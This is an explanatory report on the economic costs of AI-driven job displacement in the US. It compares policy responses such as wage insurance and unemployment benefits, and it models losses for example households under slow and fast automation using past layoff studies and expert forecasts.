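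Critics of special programmes for workers displaced by AI would rather improve the help available to everyone who loses a job. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" because nobody knows which workers will need help, and recommends fixing unemployment insurance first. Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason. Equitable Growth adds that a special programme could be unfair if AI mainly displaces well-paid professionals, because they could receive far more than a low-paid worker who loses a job for an ordinary reason.

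Better unemployment insurance would still end when someone took a lower-paid job, and it wouldn't provide training for a new occupation. Equitable Growth therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who face unusual difficulties.

Solon and Gramm's *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* rejects both approaches, arguing that earlier programmes did little for the workers involved and raised costs for everyone else. The official TAA evaluation supports this argument, but the later studies of retraining and wage insurance don't. Overall, the evidence favours choosing programmes carefully over abandoning them all.

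Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which wage insurance would cover job losses that show signs of a structural cause, whether or not that cause was AI. The signs could include a mass layoff, falling employment in the worker's occupation, or a large pay cut in the next job. Some would work better than others for gradual automation. A mass-layoff rule would miss employers that cut jobs slowly, and official figures might not show that an occupation was shrinking until many people had left it.

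The size of the pay cut looks like the most practical test, because the government can check it against pay records without asking what caused the job loss. It would also give the most money to the people with the largest losses. Its main weakness is that some of them, such as older workers who never find another job, would have no new salary to compare with the old one, so they would still need unemployment benefits and help looking for work.

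## What do these findings predict for households under slow and fast automation?

A worker who earned $60,000 a year would lose about $84,000 over twenty years if automation is slow and jobs are plentiful, and about $168,000 if it is fast and the labour market is weak. Unemployment benefits would replace only about 9% of either loss. Families with little saved would have to cut their spending most, and graduates who had never been hired would receive no benefits. These amounts are illustrative calculations based on past layoffs, not published forecasts.

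### A projection for a worker on $60,000

The two totals use Davis and von Wachter's present-value losses for US men, which were 1.4 years of pay when unemployment was below 6% and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. The slow path combines the 1.4-year loss with Levy Yeyati's 14.6-year transition, and the fast path combines the 2.8-year loss with the 4.4-year transition.

Many careers could produce those totals. In this example, the worker on the slow path spends three months without a job and then earns 9% less than before. On the fast path, the worker spends a year without a job and then earns 15% less. At a 5% discount rate, the losses come to almost exactly 1.4 and 2.8 years of pay.

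The benefits follow New York's rules, which would give this worker $577 a week for up to 26 weeks. The low and high spending responses are the Danish figures for households with and without two months' income saved. Those figures cover two years, so the table applies them only to the first two years.

| Step | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost over twenty years, present value | $84,300 | $168,800 |
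| Part lost in the first two years | $24,200 | $68,600 |
| Unemployment benefits | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Left for the household to cover in the first two years | $16,700 | $53,600 |
| Spending cut in those years, low response (11%) | $1,800 | $5,900 |
| Spending cut in those years, high response (41%) | $6,800 | $22,000 |
| Earnings lost in years 3 to 20, present value | $60,100 | $100,200 |

Benefits cover 31% of the first two years' loss on the slow path, close to the US average of 32%. They cover only 22% on the fast path, because they run out halfway through the year without work.

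The last row is the hardest to turn into a spending forecast. If households cut spending by 17% of a lasting loss, as one US estimate suggests, the later cut would be about $10,000 on the slow path and $17,000 on the fast one. The simplest model of saving implies a much larger cut, equal to the full loss. All the amounts are before tax, and federal taxes would have taken roughly a fifth of the lost pay, so take-home income falls by less.

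### Which exposed workers could adapt?

The projection gives everyone the same loss, but people differ in how well they could cope with it. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the US workforce. It combines four characteristics of the people in each occupation:

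- how much money they could reach quickly, after subtracting unsecured debts such as credit cards
- how well their skills would transfer to other jobs
- how densely packed with jobs their local areas are
- what share of them are 55 or older, which lowers the score

The measure of skill transfer for occupation i is:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ eⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the number of jobs in occupation j, gⱼ is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the skills of occupations i and j. An occupation scores well if its skills resemble those of large, growing occupations.

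Manning and Aguirre measure how many standard deviations each occupation is from the average on each of the four characteristics, then take the mean. They rank the occupations by this mean from 0 to 100, weighted by employment. A score of 14 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 14% of US workers.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
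| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (not legal, medical or executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) count 37.1 million workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Most of these 6.1 million do clerical and administrative work, and about 86% are women. College towns and state capitals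 have the highest shares of them, because universities and state governments employ many clerks.

The outlook for the 26.5 million is good partly because of their savings. Of the four characteristics, savings correlate most strongly with AI exposure (0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills). Savings protect a family's spending, but Manning and Aguirre acknowledge there is little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs. A well-paid analyst could therefore cope better than a secretary and still lose just as large a share of pay.

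The index also scores occupations, so a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco gets the same score as a 56-year-old one who has spent a whole career at one small firm, even though the younger one has better prospects. Even individual characteristics predicted little of the variation in losses after the German plant closures, so the index is useful for choosing contrasting households but not for adjusting estimates of their losses.

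### Three households

The three households below each have a salary of $60,000 to make the results comparable. The first is a 57-year-old accountant who has worked for one employer for twenty years and has $60,000 saved. Despite their savings, accountants rank only in the middle of the highly exposed occupations because many are older or have specialised skills.

The second is a couple in their early thirties with $4,000 in savings. The woman is an administrative assistant, and her partner earns $50,000 in a job that AI doesn't threaten. The third is a graduate who trained as a web designer and expected to start on $60,000, but can't find a job. Web designers have the highest score in the index, but the index describes people who already work in the occupation.

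The table shows wage insurance without the age and pay limits of the old US scheme.

| Household and path | Earnings lost, present value | Ordinary benefits | Spending cut in first two years | Value of 26 more weeks of benefits | Value of wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, slow | $57,400 | $7,500 | $1,800 | $0 | $5,400 |
| Accountant, fast | $124,000 | $15,000 | $5,900 | $15,000 | $6,750 |
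| Couple, slow | $84,300 | $7,500 | $6,800 | $0 | $5,400 |
| Couple, fast | $168,800 | $15,000 | $22,000 | $15,000 | $6,750 |
| Graduate, slow | $24,000 | $0 | not estimated | $0 | $0 |
| Graduate, fast | $71,000 | $0 | not estimated | $0 | $0 |

**The accountant** loses less in total than the younger worker because he planned to retire at 67, so his loss lasts ten years instead of twenty. On the fast path, the household has to make up $53,600 in the first two years. If it cuts spending by only $5,900 and takes the rest from savings, it will use about four-fifths of the $60,000 it has saved.

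The 57-year-old's greater risk is that he never works again. Ten years without pay would cost him $486,000 in present value, about four times the fast-path loss in the table. Davis and von Wachter studied men aged 50 or under, so their averages may understate this risk for someone his age.

The old wage insurance scheme would have paid him nothing on either path, because his new salary would be above its $50,000 limit. Without that limit, it would pay him half of the pay gap for two years on the slow path, but for only eighteen months on the fast path, because the two-year period starts when his unemployment benefits run out. If he had 26 more weeks of benefits, that period would start six months later and the insurance would pay $9,000.

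Wage insurance could be worth more if it got him back to work sooner. If he started a job four months earlier, he would earn an extra $17,000 at his new salary, close to the gain of over $18,000 that Hyman and colleagues found for workers around 50.

**The couple** would have to cover the same loss with far less money. If her partner's extra pay covered 17% of the lost income, as in Danish couples, that and their $4,000 in savings would cover about $6,800 of the $16,700 lost on the slow path. They could probably find the remaining $9,900 by cutting back and pausing their retirement saving. On the fast path they would have to find $40,500. Even if they cut spending by $22,000, they would need another $18,500 from borrowing, relatives or money they would otherwise have saved.

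Another 26 weeks of benefits would help them most, because the money would arrive in the six months when she had neither pay nor benefits. Their spending cut would shrink from $22,000 to about $15,800. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about a more generous policy that would pay 75% of previous wages for up to eighteen months. That policy would give her $45,000 instead of $15,000 and reduce the spending cut to about $9,700.

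Her age may help her recover, as it did for younger workers in Goldman's April study. Lichtenberg reports that people in that study who took vocational or technical training within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade. For someone on $60,000, that is about $1,200 more a year by the end of the decade, though the people who trained may have had better prospects anyway. But women displaced in past recessions lost more than men, so the fast-path figure could be too low for her.

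**The graduate** doesn't lose a job, so the estimates for displaced workers don't apply. On the slow path, the earnings gap follows the pattern from Canadian recessions, starting at 9% and closing over ten years. On the fast path, the gap never closes because the junior jobs don't come back. Each six months without work would add about $27,000 to either figure.

Unemployment benefits and wage insurance both depend on past pay, so only a jobseeker's allowance open to first-time applicants would help. Labour experts warn more broadly that unemployment insurance is unlikely to cover many of the workers most at risk from AI (Casselman, 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*).

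According to Lichtenberg, Goldman found that students increasingly choose degrees that lead to faster-growing jobs less exposed to AI. Someone who has just finished a degree in web design can no longer make that choice.

### How many workers might lose their jobs?

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7% of US workers over about ten years. The bank's economists had earlier given a range of 3 to 14%. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by October they had raised their estimate to as much as 9%, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%.

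Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, then applies the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses. The result depends on AI displacing about as many workers per unit of productivity gain as earlier technologies did.

An average across the whole workforce makes the harm look small. If 6 to 7% of workers each lose 1.4 years of pay, the average loss is:

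0.06 × 1.4 = 0.08 years of pay, and 0.07 × 1.4 = 0.10 years of pay

For workers earning $60,000, that is a loss of $5,000 to $5,900 each, averaged across all workers, or about $7,600 if 9% are displaced. But in the 9% case, 91 of every 100 workers lose nothing from displacement, and the other nine lose an average of $84,000. Even among those nine, $84,000 would not be a typical loss if losses were as uneven as in the German plant closures.

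The 1.4-year figure is also probably too high for the whole group Goldman counts. It applies to steady workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, but fewer than half of the Americans displaced in 2023–25 had held their job for at least three years.

Other estimates measure different outcomes. The McKinsey Global Institute projects that 6 to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation by 2035 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*), though some could do so without being laid off. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4% within five years, but larger losses over ten to fifteen years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers.

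### Would fast automation create a weak labour market?

Goldman's 9% is about 15 million people. If their job losses followed Levy Yeyati's adoption curves, displacement would peak at about 1.1 million extra workers a year on the slow path and 3.75 million on the fast one. About 2.5 million Americans are already displaced each year, so the fast path would more than double the usual number at its peak.

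If these workers took about nine and a half months to get back to work, as in Levy Yeyati's model without a queue, unemployment would be about 0.5 percentage points higher at the peak of the slow path and 1.8 points higher at the peak of the fast path. The slow-path figure is close to Goldman's own estimate of 0.6 points for a ten-year transition. The fast-path increase would raise unemployment from about 4% to just under 6%.

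That is still below the 8% unemployment rate at which Davis and von Wachter found losses of 2.8 years' pay, so displacing 9% of workers quickly would probably not be enough to double each worker's loss. The fast-path figures would apply only if automation displaced a much larger share of workers or coincided with a recession.

Automation layoffs could quite plausibly coincide with a recession. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in expansions and fell sharply in downturns. Across 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. A transition could look slow for years and then produce many of its layoffs in a recession, when new jobs are hardest to find.

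There was little sign of such a wave in autumn 2026. US employers laid off only 1% of their staff in September. Goldman expects one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI displacement begins to have a larger effect.

Briggs also expects the economy to create enough jobs for the people whom AI displaces. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June, he said that about 30 million US jobs appear each year and 29 million disappear, so job creation would need to speed up by only 5%. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of 30 million is 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over a decade. But past displaced workers lost years of pay even in economies that were creating plenty of jobs. New jobs do little to help people who can't readily move into them, such as a 57-year-old accountant when the openings are for electricians.

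### What experts expect for employment

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts under different assumptions about what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and it outperforms all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers at their jobs.

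| Economists' median forecast for the United States | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61.5% | about 59% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment at ages 20–24, 2030 | 9% | 11% |
| Median household income, 2030 | $83,046 | $87,000 |
| Median household income, 2050 | $91,864 | $100,000 |

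The unemployment forecasts look mild because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Combining the first two measures shows the change better. In the rapid scenario, about 52% of adults would have jobs in 2050, compared with about 56% in the slow one. These figures are approximate because the two medians come from separate questions.

In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the fall in participation to AI and the rest to causes such as an ageing population. The part they attribute to AI is about 4.2% of adults, or roughly 10 million people.

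Median household income is higher in the rapid scenario, even though fewer people work. The median is the income of the household in the middle, so it goes up if AI raises the incomes of most families, even while a minority lose years of pay. A forecast of rising median income is therefore consistent with the losses in the three examples.

The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average, and they were very unsure what would happen under it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives their 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 as 45.5% to 61%. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since, so the 14% may now be too low. Faster AI progress would still leave the economic effects uncertain. Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed more about the effects of very capable AI than about whether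 it would arrive.

### What would make the losses larger?

The next job might be automated too. If the worker on the slow path loses the second job after five years, spends another three months out of work and takes another 9% pay cut, the loss over twenty years rises from $84,300 to about $136,000. Past averages already include some repeat job losses, but automation could make them more common if people move from one exposed job to a similar one. For example, a secretary's skills transfer most easily to other clerical work, which is also where AI is most capable.

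Pay might also fall for people who keep their jobs. Suppose AI lowers pay across an occupation by 5%, from $60,000 to $57,000, and displaced workers earn 9% less than those who stay. A standard comparison of the two groups would show a loss of $5,130 a year. But the displaced workers would have lost $8,130, and the comparison would leave out the $3,000 lost by each worker who stayed.

Small pay cuts could do more total harm than layoffs. If nine workers out of 100 lose $84,000 each, their combined loss is $756,000. A 1% pay cut lasting twenty years would cost the other 91 nearly as much, about $714,000 in present value. The best study of AI and pay so far, from Denmark, ruled out average changes of more than 2%, but not a 1% cut.

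Whether pay falls may depend on which tasks AI takes over. Neil Thompson of MIT gives two examples on the podcast. Satellite navigation replaced the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the routes, so many more people could do the job and pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer but better-paid proofreaders. The first kind of automation displaces few workers but lowers pay for nearly everyone in the occupation, while the second causes more layoffs but raises pay for those who remain.

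Losses would also grow if many occupations declined together. Manning and Aguirre give the example of large numbers of displaced clerical workers moving into child care. AI can do little of that work, but the extra applicants could hold down pay. They base their index mostly on isolated job losses, so it would be least reliable when many occupations decline at once.

### What would make them smaller?

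Stronger demand for workers would help most directly, because people would find jobs sooner and at higher pay. If the worker on the slow path went straight into a job at the old salary, almost all of the $84,300 loss would disappear.

Lower prices would help everyone. If AI made living costs 5% lower than they would otherwise be, a salary of $54,600 would buy as much as about $57,500 would have. That would make up for roughly half of the slow-path worker's yearly pay cut. Lower prices wouldn't help much with a mortgage payment fixed before the layoff, and AI may do little to reduce the cost of housing.

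Governments could also tax some of the gains and give the money to displaced workers. Paying $84,000 to each of the 15 million workers in Goldman's displacement estimate would cost about $1.3 trillion, or $126 billion a year for ten years. If AI raised US output by 15%, the gain would eventually be about $4.5 trillion a year at the economy's 2025 size. Full compensation would therefore take about 3% of the eventual yearly gain, although much of the money would be needed before that gain arrived. The money might still not reach the right families, since existing programmes replace only a small part of lasting losses.

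### When do past layoffs stop being a guide?

Past averages come from economies in which most displaced workers eventually found another job at somewhat lower pay. If few comparable jobs remained, this pattern would no longer hold. A worker who never earned again would lose $785,000 over twenty years in present value, more than four times the fast-path figure.

Average losses would exceed the historical range even if only a small share of displaced workers never worked again. If 12% never did and the rest had the slow-path loss, the average would already reach $168,000. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, 26% leave the labour force for good, which would raise the average to about $266,000, or 4.4 years of pay. These figures are somewhat too high, because people who leave the labour force tend to be older and have fewer working years to lose.

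Manning and Aguirre cite research by Neffke and colleagues in which displaced workers who moved to jobs that required more skill caught up within seven years, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did. If AI also takes over many of the more skilled jobs, fewer people will be able to recover this way.

Peak displacement on Levy Yeyati's fast path is nearly six times the recent US rate, well outside recent experience. At that speed, the $168,000 figure is better read as a minimum for the average displaced worker than as a forecast. At Goldman's pace of 9% over a decade, with most other occupations still hiring, past layoffs remain a reasonable guide.
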